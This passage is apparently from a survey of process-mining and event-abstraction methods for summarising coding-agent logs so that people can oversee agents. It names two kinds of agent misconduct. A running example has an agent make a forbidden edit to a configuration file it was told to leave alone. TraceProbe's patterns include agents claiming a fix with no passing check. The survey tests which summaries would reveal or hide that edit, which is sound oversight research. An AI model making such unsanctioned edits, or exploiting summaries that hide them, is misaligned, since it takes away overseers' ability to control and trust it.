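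A more cautious way to use repeats is to shorten the log temporarily. Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and La Rosa (2020), in *Efficient Conformance Checking using Approximate Alignment Computation with Tandem Repeats*, cut each tandem repeat down to two copies to speed up the comparison of a log with a process model. Their technique can then extend the result to the full original trace. A summary of an agent's run could similarly show "edit and test, three times" as a heading that expands to show all six events.

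### Actions that occur close together

A person may do the same job in a slightly different order each time, which prevents an exact match. In *Activity Mining by Global Trace Segmentation*, Günther, Rozinat and van der Aalst instead score pairs of activities by how often and how closely they occur together. For each event in the log, their program checks a fixed number of earlier events. Each time it finds activity *x* before activity *y* in that range, it adds *i* × *aⁿ* to the pair's score, where *i* is usually 1, *a* is a number between 0 and 1, and *n* is the number of events in between.

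The program then builds a hierarchy by merging the two activities with the highest score into a cluster, treating that cluster as a single activity, and repeating until only one cluster remains. The score between two clusters is the lowest score between any member of one and any member of the other, so one high-scoring pair is not enough to give two clusters a high score. An analyst chooses a level of the hierarchy with a slider. The program then replaces each event's name with the name of its cluster at that level and collapses consecutive events from the same cluster into one.

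Suppose the program looks back two events in the 18-event run, with *i* = 1 and *a* = 0.5. When events are labeled by action type, "edit" and "run the new test" score 6.5, and the next pair, "edit" and "run all tests", scores 2.5. The program therefore merges "edit" and "run the new test" first, which collapses events 6 to 12 into one entry. Event 14, the later repair of parser.py, gets the same name as this entry, even though the agent never ran the new test in that round. When the labels include file names, "edit parser.py" and "run test_repro.py" merge first, while "edit settings.toml" stays separate through the first four merges because it occurs only once and so can accumulate only a small score.

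Günther and colleagues tested the method at ASML, which makes wafer scanners, the machines that print circuits onto chips. ASML's engineers had sorted the individual tests for these machines into 23 job steps. The researchers set their program to produce 23 clusters and compared the two groupings. Many clusters combined several job steps, and some job steps were split between clusters. The researchers then built a process model from each grouping, using the same discovery algorithm and settings. The two models were similarly complex, but the one based on clusters had a conformance score of 0.46, against 0.28 for the one based on the engineers' grouping.

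This is good evidence that a manual list of steps can differ from the way people work, but weaker evidence that the clusters were better steps. Günther and colleagues scored the models on the same log from which they derived the clusters, which favors the clusters, and they say that an expert should still compare them with the engineers' mapping. They also had to leave out 176 of the 360 test codes because the manual mapping did not include them. Automatic grouping has an advantage here, since a hand-written list of steps goes out of date.

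The method's main weakness for agents is that each activity can belong to only one cluster, so every "Edit" is put in the same cluster, as happened at event 14. Günther and colleagues had earlier tried clustering individual events by their surroundings, which avoids this restriction, but report that the running time grew exponentially with the size of the log. The newer method's running time grows in proportion to the log's size, so an analyst can move the slider and see the result at once.

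### Pauses in the work

Many people work in bursts, such as using a website and coming back a day later. *From Low-Level Events to Activities* (de Leoni and Dundar, 2019) uses these pauses to divide a log into sessions. The analyst sets a threshold Δ, and a new session begins wherever the time between two consecutive events is at least Δ. If events occur at times 1, 3, 4, 10 and 13 and Δ is 5, the first three form one session and the last two form another.

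The program turns each session into a list of numbers, one for each activity. The number can be a count of the activity or the average time the person spent on it. A clustering algorithm groups sessions with similar numbers, and each session becomes one step in the shorter log, with a start and an end. To help people name the clusters, the program draws a heat map of the activities that dominate each one. If nobody names a cluster, the program can name it after its dominant activity.

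De Leoni and Dundar applied this to werk.nl, a Dutch government website for job seekers. The log had 335,655 events in 2,624 traces. They set Δ to 15 minutes, because the site logs visitors out after that time, and encoded sessions by duration so that a 30-minute visit to a page would count for more than three one-minute visits. They compared K-means clustering, which requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, with DBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves unusual sessions out.

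| Clustering | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| DBSCAN, unusual sessions removed | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, unusual sessions added to the nearest cluster | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Discarding the unusual sessions more than halved the fitness, so they mattered to the process. Putting them back gave the best balance, but each one then took the name of a cluster it fit poorly. The scores also compare the models with the shortened log, so they measure how well a model describes the order of sessions, not how much detail was lost inside them.

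The resulting model was simple enough to interpret. It showed that visitors usually began with the home page and the list of tasks the agency had set them, then searched for jobs or updated their details. A member of the agency's staff called the model the most understandable analysis of the site they had seen, which is encouraging but is one person's opinion.

De Leoni and Dundar also applied the method to building permits in a Dutch municipality, with 44,354 events, 832 cases and 304 activities. They set Δ to eight hours so that each day's work would form a session. The model had a fitness of 0.79, but the software never finished computing its precision. The shorter log also let them compare employees. The step "enter senddate procedure confirmation" occurred in 67% of the cases handled by one employee and in 13.7% of the others, a difference that would have been hard to see among 304 activities.

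Clustering sessions instead of activities lets the same activity appear in several steps. On werk.nl, visitors opened the page "werkmap" with the task list in some sessions and with job vacancies in others, although the task list and the vacancies were unrelated. De Leoni and Dundar object that the method of Günther and colleagues would treat two pages that are each linked to a third as if they were also linked to each other.

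The assumption about pauses does not suit agents. An agent usually starts its next call as soon as it has the result of the last one, so most gaps in its log reflect how long a tool or the language model took. In the 18-event run, the longest gap might come after the full test run starts at event 13. A cut there would separate the failing tests from the edit that fixes them. Encoding by duration would have a similar problem, because a slow test suite could outweigh everything else the agent did.

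Other events could mark the boundaries instead. A user's message often starts a new piece of work, a commit often ends one, and launching a sub-agent hands over a defined task. These boundaries would help most in long sessions with many requests. They help little with the 18-event run, which has one request and one commit. Cutting after the commit would leave events 1 to 17 in one group and the push in the other.

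With a group that large, clustering by counts would also hide event 11. The group contains three edits to parser.py, four runs of the new test and one edit to settings.toml, so its cluster would probably be named after editing parser.py and testing. The heat map would not show the settings.toml edit either if such edits were rare across the log, because the program leaves out activities with values near zero in every cluster.

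### Small fragments of process

Events 14 and 15, "edit, run all tests", are another round of the same work as events 7 and 8, "edit, run the new test", but a tandem array cannot capture this. A small process model could, by specifying that a file edit is followed by running either the new test or all the tests. Researchers call this a local process model. It typically describes up to five activities and may contain choices, loops and activities that can occur in any order.

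*Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (Tax, 2019) develops local process models for data without any prescribed process, such as sensor records of people's daily activities at home. A single model may not describe a whole day accurately, but short sequences such as opening the cupboard and then using the kettle may still recur. Coding agents similarly have no prescribed number of times to read a file before editing it, but short routines may recur within very different runs.

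*Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models* (Mannhardt and Tax, 2017) uses these fragments as steps. Its program first searches the log for local process models and ranks them by how many events they account for. It removes fragments that cover almost the same activities as a higher-ranked one, then finds where the remaining fragments fit each trace and replaces each occurrence with a single event. An ordinary discovery algorithm then builds a process model from the shorter log.

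The fragment "edit, then run either the new test or all the tests" fits events 7–8, 9–10, 11–12 and 14–15 of the 18-event run when matched by action type. Replacing each pair with "attempt a fix" leaves 14 entries. This describes the work better than the tandem array did, since it shows four attempts instead of three, but those attempts still include the forbidden edit. If the fragment specifies edits to parser.py, it matches only three times, and events 11 and 12 stay unchanged in the log.

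Mannhardt and Tax add events that no fragment matches back into the shortened trace, because they do not expect the fragments to cover the whole process. This is safer for a supervisor than the approach of Li and colleagues, which deletes whatever the analyst has not selected. However, the paper's worked example does not fully follow this rule. The original trace contains two events of type X, which the fragment does not include, and neither appears in the result. Anyone who uses the method for oversight should check that the software keeps unmatched events.

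In trials on five real logs, abstraction improved the F-score, which combines fitness and precision, on three of them. On a log of closed IT problems, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.86 while fitness fell from 0.84 to 0.65, and the F-score rose from 0.65 to 0.74. This trade-off might suit an analyst looking for the usual pattern but not a supervisor looking for exceptions, which are likely to be among the behaviour the model can no longer replay.

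The best number of fragments also varied. One was enough for the log of IT problems, while a log of hospital patients with sepsis needed five. Mannhardt and Tax found no general rule for choosing this number, so the method is not yet fully automatic.

Local process models can also group events that are not next to each other, because the program ignores activities outside the fragment when it looks for a match. The fragment "create a test, run it, delete it" could therefore connect event 5 with event 16. This can also produce false matches, such as an edit early in a run and an unrelated test an hour later. Tax's thesis includes a method that limits how much time or how many events may separate the parts. *Event Abstraction for Partial Order Patterns*, by Li, van Zelst and van der Aalst, deals with patterns that fix the order of only some of their events. Such patterns would suit an agent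 that may read two files in either order but must finish both before editing.

### Using context to interpret an action

The same action can belong to different steps. At event 6 the agent runs test_repro.py to confirm that the bug exists, and at event 12 it runs the same file to check the fix. A hidden Markov model can separate the two using the events around them. In this model, a process moves through states that the log does not record, such as "investigating" or "repairing". Each state has a probability of producing each event and a probability of being followed by each other state.

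Van Zelst and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Alharbi, Bulpitt and Johnson that applies hidden Markov models to event logs. It chooses the number of states by comparing how well models of different sizes explain the data. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most likely sequence of states for each trace, and each state becomes a step. A test run could then belong to an "investigating" step if it follows several searches, or to a "repairing" step if it follows an edit.

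But a method that interprets events by their neighbours tends to group an unusual event with the ordinary ones around it. If "edit settings.toml" is rare in every state, event 11 provides little evidence of which state the agent is in, so the model would most likely use the surrounding edits and tests to assign it to "repairing". The sequence of steps alone would not show that the event was unusual, but software could still flag it because its probability within that state would be low.

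Tax uses context more simply, by splitting an activity before any grouping. In the smart-home data, the time of day splits "eating" into breakfast, lunch and dinner. The time of day means little for an agent, but an event's position in the run could be used in a similar way. A program could label a test "test before the first edit" or "test after an edit", which would separate event 6 from events 8, 10 and 12 without any statistics.

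The wording and attributes of events can also supply context. Van Zelst and colleagues describe a method by Sánchez-Charles and colleagues that groups sequences of events with similar meanings. It uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. This could help match test commands whose names vary between projects. A method by Folino and colleagues clusters events by their recorded attributes, without using their order. It could distinguish event 11, which concerns a different file, from the other edits if the file path is among the attributes and carries enough weight relative to the others.

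### Why a frequent pattern may not be a step

All of these methods find statistical structure, but van Zelst and colleagues warn that the patterns are not guaranteed to match real activities. In agent logs, some of the most frequent patterns may come from the scaffold or from a model's habits. If a scaffold requires the agent to read a file before each edit, "read, edit" will recur throughout the log, whether the agent is fixing a bug, writing documentation or changing a configuration it was told to leave alone. The pair would score highly on any measure of repetition, but a developer would learn almost nothing from it about the purpose of the work.

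Conversely, a meaningful step may never recur in the same form. An agent might look for a fault with one search in one run and with twenty file reads and a debugging script in the next. A programmer would call both "find the fault" because of what the agent was trying to learn, but the sequence and timing of the actions don't show that purpose. The methods also leave groups without meaningful names or name them after their most common activity, so a person or another program still has to identify each group's purpose.

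## Finding steps with rules, process patterns and labelled examples

People can also define the steps in advance and have a program find them in the log. They might supply a small process model of each step, runs whose steps they have already labelled, limits on what a group of actions may contain, or hand-written rules. All of these take work before the first summary appears, and all can go wrong when an agent does something nobody anticipated.

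### Matching expert patterns to a log

Nurses at a Norwegian hospital use a digital whiteboard that records every change they make to it, together with signals from the call buttons in patients' rooms. When a nurse presses the button on entering a room, the system stores an event named "CallSignal1". The nurse may be making a routine visit or answering an alarm, and the event looks the same in both cases. Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues (2016), in *From Low-Level Events to Activities – A Pattern-based Approach*, separate the two with activity patterns. An activity pattern is a small process model of the events that one activity should leave in the log:

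| Activity | Expected events |
|---|---|
| Shift | the responsible nurse changes; within 30 minutes, a nurse presses the button in the room; a second press resets it |
| Alarm | the patient triggers an alarm; within 10 minutes, a nurse presses the button; a second press resets it |
| Handover | the responsible nurse changes |

An analyst combines the patterns into one larger model by specifying which can repeat, overlap or exclude each other. For example, a patient has only one responsible nurse at a time, so "Shift" and "Alarm" cannot overlap, but a handover can take place during an alarm.

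The software then computes an alignment between this model and each trace by pairing recorded events with steps of the model. A recorded event can stay unpaired if it fits nowhere, and an expected step can stay unpaired if the log has no event for it. The model steps in the alignment, paired or not, must form a sequence that the model allows. Each unpaired item adds a penalty, and the software searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. In one trace, a patient triggers an alarm at minute 310, a nurse presses the button at 311, the responsible nurse changes at 312, and someone resets the button at 315. The best alignment groups these events into one alarm with a handover in the middle and has no penalty. An earlier alarm in the same trace has no reset, but the software still recognises it, with a penalty for the one missing event.

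The hospital's log had 286,000 events from 8,487 patient visits. With help from an expert who had watched the nurses work, the researchers wrote 18 patterns, which accounted for 91% of the recorded behaviour. The computation took an hour and produced a log of 103,027 activities. In that log, nurses who answered an alarm without pressing the button on arrival finished after 1.5 minutes on average, compared with 7.3 minutes for those who pressed it. The alignment also revealed a mistake in the pattern for "Alarm Assist": 17% of the expected events were missing because the pattern required an alarm before the assist button was pressed, but nurses can press it without one.

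A developer could write similar patterns for the 18-event run:

| Step | Expected events |
|---|---|
| find the fault | one or more searches or reads |
| reproduce the bug | create a test file, run it |
| attempt a fix | edit a source file, run tests one or more times |
| clean up and publish | delete the test file, commit, push |

Suppose the first step occurs once, at the start, and the others can occur in any order and any number of times but cannot overlap. The best-fitting alignment then has six steps: events 1–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–13, 14–15 and 16–18. Its only mismatch is event 11, which falls within the second attempt at a fix but matches nothing in it because settings.toml is not a source file.

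This is a better result than any of the unsupervised methods gave. The alignment singles out the forbidden edit even though nobody wrote a rule against changing the configuration. However, Mannhardt and colleagues build the abstracted log only from steps of the model, so event 11 would not appear in it. The developer would learn of the edit only if the software also listed the unmatched events. On a real log, that list could be long. In the hospital, 9% of events matched nothing, and the researchers reasonably treated them as noise. The edit would also be missing from the list if the pattern had allowed edits to any file, because event 11 would then have matched and been hidden within a third attempt at a fix.

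A different risk is that the software fills in missing events. If an agent edits parser.py and never tests the edit, the software can either leave the edit unmatched or insert a test run that the log lacks. Both carry a penalty of one. If it inserts the test run, the abstracted log will contain a complete "attempt a fix", with an end time copied from a neighbouring event, and a reader will believe that the agent tested its work. *Guided Process Discovery* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2018) lets users set the penalties, so a developer could prevent this by giving an inserted test run a much higher penalty than an unmatched edit.

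The 2018 method also checks the whole procedure. After discovering a process model from the abstracted log, the software replaces each activity with its full pattern and compares the expanded model with the original events. The researchers tried this on about 1,000 hospital cases of suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They wrote two patterns by hand and ran a discovery algorithm on each department's events to get three more. The expanded model had a fitness of 0.97 on the original log, so the abstraction had not led the discovery algorithm far from what happened. Comparing a model only with the shortened log, as in the werk.nl study, cannot reveal errors introduced by the abstraction.

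Two limits matter for agents. If a sequence fits two patterns equally well, the software picks one arbitrarily. Aligning long traces also takes a lot of computing power. The hospital's traces averaged 34 events, but an agent's run can have thousands.

### Learning steps from labelled runs

To write a pattern, an expert has to know which events a step produces. Marking where each step begins and ends in a finished run is often easier. In *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques*, Tax and Sidorova (2016) train a statistical model on traces in which every event is already labelled with its step, then use it to label the rest of the log.

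Their motivating example is a home with sensors on its cupboards. When the resident opens the cabinet for dishes and cups, that can be part of a meal or, if the medicine cabinet and the tap are also involved, part of taking medicine. A conditional random field chooses between such labels by considering the whole trace. It gives each possible sequence of labels *y* for a sequence of events *x* the probability

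*p*(*y* | *x*) = (1 / *Z*(*x*)) × exp( Σₜ Σₖ *λₖ* *fₖ*(*t*, *yₜ*₋₁, *yₜ*, *x*) )

Each feature *fₖ* measures one clue at position *t*. For an agent's log, a feature might be 1 if the label is "check the fix" and the agent has just edited a file, and 0 otherwise. Training gives each feature a weight *λₖ*, and *Z*(*x*) scales the results so that the probabilities of all label sequences add up to one. A feature can depend on the previous label *yₜ*₋₁, so the label chosen for one event affects the label chosen for the next. A conditional random field can use an action's type, file path and result together because, unlike a hidden Markov model, it does not require these clues to be independent of each other.

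Tax and Sidorova derive their features from standard attributes of event logs. Some features estimate how often the last few events led to a given label in the training data. Others use the person or department involved, the time of day, or the time an activity took. The training method pushes most weights to zero, so the finished model uses only a few of these features. The software then merges neighbouring events with the same label into one step with a start and an end.

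To score the result, they count the steps someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the predicted sequence into the true one, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from one. On real sensor data from a home, with each day held out in turn, the average score was 0.70, or about three corrections for a day with ten activities. The process model built from raw sensor events allowed almost any order, whereas the one built from predicted labels showed a recognisable routine of breakfast, a shower, leaving the house, and dinner. On a simulated photocopier log, the score was 0.97, and the labelling model assigned all 7,570 events in which the drum started or stopped spinning to the right one of two steps. A simulated machine is much more regular than a person at home, and agents probably fall somewhere between the two.

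The obvious obstacle for agent logs is that someone has to read and label enough long runs to train the model, which is the work the summary is supposed to save. But the labels can distinguish steps that matter. If the labelled runs include a step called "change the configuration" and the features include the file path, the model can learn to give event 11 that label. Otherwise, if the labelled runs contain no such step, the model has to give event 11 one of the available labels, most likely "repair". If the test runs in between also have that label, the collapse would then merge events 7 to 15 into one long repair.

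Such an omission would barely lower the score of a long run. Suppose the true sequence has 40 steps, including "repair, change the configuration, repair", and the model predicts a single "repair" in place of those three. The prediction needs two corrections, so it still scores 0.95.

### Setting limits on what a group may contain

An analyst who doesn't know what the steps are may still know what a good summary must not do. In *GECCO* (Rebmann, Weidlich and van der Aa, 2021), the analyst states these requirements as constraints, and the software searches for the best grouping that satisfies all of them.

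In the paper's example of a request-handling process, a clerk receives a request and checks it casually or thoroughly, a manager accepts or rejects it, and a clerk then sets a priority, informs the customer and archives the file. The checks and decisions occur close together, so a method that relies only on behaviour might merge them and hide the transfer from clerk to manager. When each group may contain only one role's work, GECCO produces four groups: the clerk's opening steps, "accept", "reject", and the clerk's closing steps. It keeps "accept" and "reject" apart because only a rejection can send a request back to the start.

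Constraints can apply to the whole grouping ("at most ten groups"), to the types of event in a group ("these two types must not be together"), or to each occurrence of a group in the log ("no more than ten minutes between consecutive events"). An analyst can relax the last kind so that only 95% of occurrences have to meet it.

Among the groupings that meet the constraints, GECCO looks for the one with the lowest total distance. The distance of a group *g* is the average, over all its occurrences *ξ* in the log, of

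interrupts(*ξ*) / |*ξ*| + missing(*ξ*, *g*) / |*g*| + 1 / |*g*|

|*ξ*| is the number of events in the occurrence and |*g*| is the number of event types in the group. The first term penalises groups with other events in between, the second penalises groups whose event types often don't appear together, and the third favours larger groups. In the 18-event run, a group of "commit" and "push" has a distance of 0 + 0 + 1/2 = 0.5. As separate groups, they would add 1 each, so GECCO would combine them. A group of "create test_repro.py" and "delete test_repro.py" has ten other events in between, so its distance is 10/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 5.5, and GECCO would keep them separate.

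A log with *n* types of event has 2ⁿ possible groups, which is too many to check when *n* is large. GECCO skips groups that cannot satisfy the constraints. For instance, if two types are not allowed in the same group, it skips every larger group that contains both. A faster version considers only groups whose types lie along a path in the directly-follows graph. A standard optimisation solver then selects from the remaining groups so that each type belongs to exactly one.

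Rebmann and colleagues tested GECCO on 121 problems, which they made by combining 13 real logs with various sets of constraints. The exhaustive version solved 78% of the problems and on average reduced the number of activity types by 63% and took 130 minutes. The fastest version solved 77%, with averages of 56% and 49 minutes. The results depended heavily on how strict the constraints were, and only 23% of the problems with the strictest set had a solution. On a log of loan applications, the researchers required that no group mix events from the bank's three computer systems. GECCO then grouped 24 types of event into seven activities, which showed the order in which the systems took part. Without the constraint, some groups contained events from all three systems.

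A constraint offers a guarantee that patterns and labelled runs do not. If the analyst specifies that edits to configuration files and edits to source files must not share a group, event 11 will have a different name from events 7 and 9 in every solution. The analyst needs to know only that configuration changes matter, not when or why an agent might make one. If no grouping satisfies all the constraints, GECCO indicates which constraints caused the failure and returns the original log, which is unreadable but not misleading.

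The guarantee covers names but not order. If GECCO records only the end of each step, a configuration edit in the middle of a longer step appears to come before that step. Recording the start as well avoids this but makes the log longer. GECCO also assigns each type of event to a single group, so the test runs at events 6 and 12 always have the same name. It gives the groups labels such as "A_Activity 1", which someone has to replace.

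### Phase rules for coding agents

Hand-written rules suit coding agents better than hospitals or banks, because nearly all attempts to fix a bug share the same broad phases. Graphectory, which Liu and colleagues published in its final form in April 2026, uses three: localisation (finding the fault), patching (changing the code) and validation (checking the change). Actions that fit none of them are labelled "general".

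Some commands can belong to only one phase, and the program looks these up in a table. For the rest, it asks whether the action concerns a test file and whether the agent has already made a patch:

| Action | Before the first patch | After the first patch |
|---|---|---|
| create or edit a test file | localisation | validation |
| create or edit any other file | patching | patching |
| search, list or read test files | localisation | validation |
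| search, list or read anything else | localisation | localisation |
| run a Python program or the tests | localisation | validation |
| anything else | general | general |

Running a test before any patch counts as trying to understand the bug, and running the same command after a patch counts as checking the fix. A conditional random field would have to learn this distinction from labelled runs.

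To build the table of commands, two of the authors and GPT-5 independently assigned each command to one or more phases. The authors worked from manuals and their own knowledge, without help from a language model. They kept the label if all three agreed. Otherwise the two authors met to decide on one, taking GPT-5's reasoning into account. Applying the resulting rules does not involve a language model.

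In the 18-event run, events 1 to 6 are all localisation, including the creation of test_repro.py and its first run. Event 7 is the first patch. From there, edits count as patching and test runs as validation, and if deleting the test file, committing and pushing count as "general", the run looks like this:

| Events | Phase |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | localisation (L) |
| 7 | patching (P) |
| 8 | validation (V) |
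| 9 | patching (P) |
| 10 | validation (V) |
| 11 | patching (P) |
| 12–13 | validation (V) |
| 14 | patching (P) |
| 15 | validation (V) |
| 16–18 | general |

Liu and colleagues compress such a sequence into a string they call a Langutory. It has one letter for each unbroken stretch of a phase, with a subscript for the number of actions if there is more than one, and it leaves out general actions. The example becomes

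L₆PVPVPV₂PV

A developer who knows the notation can see that the agent investigated first and then went through four rounds of changing and checking. But the forbidden edit is now the third P, which looks the same as the other three. The tool can also check whether a run follows the order that the agent's instructions prescribe, and the example does. That order is localisation, patching and validation, with returns to earlier phases allowed.

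The strings are most useful for finding steps missing from a run. In one of the researchers' examples, the scaffold SWE-agent correctly fixed the same bug with two different models, producing the strings L₅P₅LPV and L₆P. The second has no V because the agent submitted its patch without running a test, which neither the pass result nor a quick look at the patch would have shown.

The rules run fast enough for very large collections. Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs in under four minutes, or about 0.06 seconds per run. The runs came from two scaffolds, each tested with four models on 500 real bugs. The average run had 8.4 stretches of phases, close to the nine in the example, but one had 188. Successful runs almost always ended in validation, while failed ones often ended in localisation or patching.

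*Graphectory Viewer*, which draws these runs as graphs with a colour for each phase, reduced logs averaging 35,664 lines to graphs averaging 34.5 nodes and 49.6 arrows. Merging identical actions removes few nodes, so most of the reduction comes from drawing each action as a single node and hiding the agent's reasoning and the tool's output until a reader clicks on it. The reduction therefore mostly reflects how much of a log is text that the agent wrote or read. The graph is still a list of actions, and marking the phases makes it something like a list of steps.

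The simplicity of the rules also causes errors. If an agent adds a temporary line to parser.py to print a value while looking for the fault, the rules count that as the first patch and treat every later test run as validation. The published rules also class `sed` as an editing command regardless of its options, so a `sed -n` that only displays part of parser.py would count as patching unless the parser has already separated displaying from editing. Some recent models do more than half of their reading with `sed -n`, so this mistake could affect whole runs.

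Liu and colleagues also apply the rules while an agent is still working. If the agent skips a phase or repeats itself, a monitor sends it a warning and may undo its last action. They tested this on 86 cases that had gone wrong repeatedly, and the share of bugs fixed rose by 7 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. This comparison favours the monitor somewhat, because a case without it counted as fixed only if all of its repeated runs succeeded. Warnings based on the phases also changed what the agents did, and the share of runs that went in circles fell by more than 90 percentage points for all three models. This suggests that the phases reflect, at least in part, how the work is going.

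### Named patterns of behaviour

Rules can also describe longer stretches of a run. TraceProbe, whose action types and effect labels provide the raw material, has a list of named patterns, each with an exact definition. Shu and colleagues report how often eight of them occur in successful and failed runs:

| Pattern | Definition | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| search loop | at least 10 searches or reads in a row, with no write or validation command between them | 41.1% | 56.1% |
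| re-read churn | at least 3 reads of one file within 10 actions, with no write to it between them | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| tool oscillation | at least 2 cycles of read, write, read on one file, where the write failed or did not last | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| no final validation | no validation command after the last source edit and within the last 5 actions | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| unsupported completion claim | the last message contains a word such as "fixed", but no check passed after the last source edit | 7.6% | 9.5% |
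| shell instead of tool | a shell command reads or searches although a dedicated tool is available | 15.0% | 14.9% |
| no plan | at least 5 writes with no planning call before them | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| redundant search | the same search twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |

Describing a run with these patterns shortens its log considerably. For example, "Searched and read for 14 actions without changing or testing anything" can replace 14 entries, and a reader can verify it by counting. However, the patterns are weak predictors of failure. The search loop is the clearest sign of failure on the list, yet about two in five successful runs contain one. It appears in 34.2% of runs on the easiest bugs and 67.6% on the hardest, so it may reflect the difficulty of the task more than a fault in the agent's approach. Runs without a final validation were slightly more likely to succeed than runs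 with one.

Shu and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged and applied them to 1,330 runs on a harder set of bugs. The search loop was again more common in failed runs, but three other patterns (tool oscillation, redundant search and the unsupported completion claim) were now more common in successful runs. An analyst could therefore reuse the definitions on new data but would have to check again whether each pattern is associated with failure or success.

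Liu and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They inspected 15% of their runs by hand, defined nine inefficient patterns, such as reopening a file or undoing a successful edit, and searched all 4,000 runs for them. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model in the study, had a high success rate but also showed more of these patterns than weaker models. Reading the same file three times may be wasteful or careful, and the sequence of actions alone is not enough to tell which.

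Only one of the eight patterns in the table, "no plan", occurs in the 18-event run, and it applies only if the scaffold offered a planning tool. The run has exactly five writes, at events 5, 7, 9, 11 and 14, and no plan before them. A developer would learn nothing about the forbidden edit from this warning, because the patterns describe how efficiently an agent works, not whether it stays within its instructions.

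Another TraceProbe pattern, "scope drift", would catch the edit by flagging any write to a file that a reference run did not change. TraceProbe aligns the two runs by finding the longest sequence of matching actions that occur in the same order in both, then examines the unmatched actions. If an earlier run had fixed the same bug by changing only parser.py, the pattern would flag the edit to settings.toml and the temporary test file. Such a reference is easy to find on a benchmark, where many agents attempt the same task, but a developer usually asks for a bug fix only once, so there is usually no other run to compare against.

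### What changes outside coding

Phase rules depend on the kind of work, as *Graphectory Viewer* acknowledges about its own rules. They can fail even on programming tasks other than repairs. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write tests for parser.py. The agent creates and runs test files but edits no other file, so no step counts as a patch under the rules. Every search, edit and test run counts as localisation, the Langutory is a single L with a large subscript, and the check against the prescribed order reports that the agent skipped both patching and validation. The evidence for TraceProbe's patterns is also narrow, because Shu and colleagues tested them only on repairs to Python projects.

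The structure of the rules may carry over to other kinds of agent better than their content. The rules work because one recognisable event, the first patch, changes the meaning of the actions after it. For an agent that writes market reports, that event might be the first draft, with web searches before it counting as research and searches after it as fact-checking. For an agent that handles refunds, it might be when money leaves the account. But an agent that monitors a system or answers a stream of unrelated questions has no such event, and the names of its tools may be the only guide to what it is doing.

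The other methods need different amounts of new work for each domain. The hospital's 18 patterns came from interviews and from watching nurses, and a new domain would need its own patterns. A conditional random field would need a new set of labelled runs. Constraints need the least new work, because a rule such as "do not mix reading data with changing it" makes sense for almost any agent whose canonical actions distinguish the two.

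## Mapping many runs into one process model

Someone who reads a single run, even a well-shortened one, often can't tell whether the agent's route was normal. Four edits before the tests pass may be typical for a project or a sign of trouble. A process model that combines many runs shows the route agents usually take, and a program can replay one run on it and mark where that run left the route. The runs should be similar jobs recorded in the same vocabulary of canonical actions, but they need not be repeated attempts at the same task, which developers rarely have.

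### The directly-follows graph of the example

If both kinds of test run share the name "test" and the names leave out the files, the 18-event run has eight kinds of action and 17 transitions from one event to the next:

| From | To | Times |
|---|---|---|
| search | read | 1 |
| read | read | 2 |
| read | create | 1 |
| create | test | 1 |
| test | edit | 4 |
| edit | test | 4 |
| test | test | 1 |
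| test | delete | 1 |
| delete | commit | 1 |
| commit | push | 1 |

The graph has eight nodes and ten arrows, and nearly half of the transitions are in the loop between "edit" and "test". To add another run, a program raises the counts on the arrows the run uses and draws a new arrow for any new pair. After a few hundred bug fixes, the counts show which routes are common.

With these names, the forbidden edit at event 11 follows one of the two busiest arrows in the graph. If the names included the file's role, "edit configuration" would have its own node. In a large collection of runs, the arrow from "test" to that node might have a count of 3, compared with 600 for the arrow from "test" to "edit source". When a program replayed the example on this graph, event 11 would stand out as a step that few other runs took, even if nobody had written a rule about it. This depends on keeping the rare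 arrows, which people sometimes filter out to tidy the graph.

### Blocks and flowers

A directly-follows graph shows only which activity came after which, so readers have to work out the overall structure themselves. The inductive miner, a discovery algorithm, looks for that structure by dividing the activities into groups. It tries four kinds of division: a choice between groups, a fixed sequence, groups that run in parallel, and a loop with a main part and a part that leads back to it. It then divides each group in the same way until only single activities remain.

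In the example, the miner would first find a sequence, because no arrow leads back from "create" to "read" or from "delete" to "test". "Edit" and "test" would stay together because arrows run both ways between them. Within that group, the miner would find a loop, with "test" as the main part and "edit" as the way back. The resulting model has these steps, in order: search, read at least once, create a test, run tests, edit and test again as often as needed, delete, commit, and push.

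A single run gives a tidy model, but agents often return to earlier work. One agent rereads files after a failed test, and another commits halfway through and continues working. These habits add backward arrows until none of the four divisions fits. The miner then tries fallback rules, the last of which produces a flower model, in which any activity can follow any other any number of times. It is named for its drawing, where the activities surround a central point like petals. A flower model can replay every possible run, so its fitness is perfect, but it shows a reader only which activities exist.

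### One state per activity

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built simpler models from twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 runs each. The agents repaired code, browsed websites, operated computers and phones, or answered customers.

The construction starts with a prefix tree, in which runs that begin with the same actions share a path until they first differ. Each node therefore represents the full sequence of actions leading to it. The tree for the 18-event run alone is a chain of 19 nodes, one for the start and one for each event. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) uses a graph of this kind, in which the first and fourth edits are different nodes because different calls came before them. A prefix tree grows with every new run, and it cannot replay a run whose order of actions is new.

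Cho and colleagues therefore merge all the nodes that the same activity leads into. The four edits in the example become one state, and the six test runs become another. The merged model always has one state per activity plus a start state, so the example shrinks from 19 nodes to nine. Finally, the program drops any arrow that occurred only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state. The result is a directly-follows graph with a start node. The models for the twelve datasets had 7 to 43 states, and the four reported construction times were all under an eighth of a second.

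If a run has *T* actions and the model can replay *k* of them, then

fitness = *k* / *T*

and the fitness for a collection is the average over its runs. For example, if a model had every arrow in the 18-event run except the last, from "commit" to "push", the fitness would be 17/18, or 0.94. Cho and colleagues built each model from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset. They also ran standard miners on the same data, with these results for six of the datasets:

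| Dataset | States | Fitness | Heuristic miner: fitness / precision | Inductive miner: fitness / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
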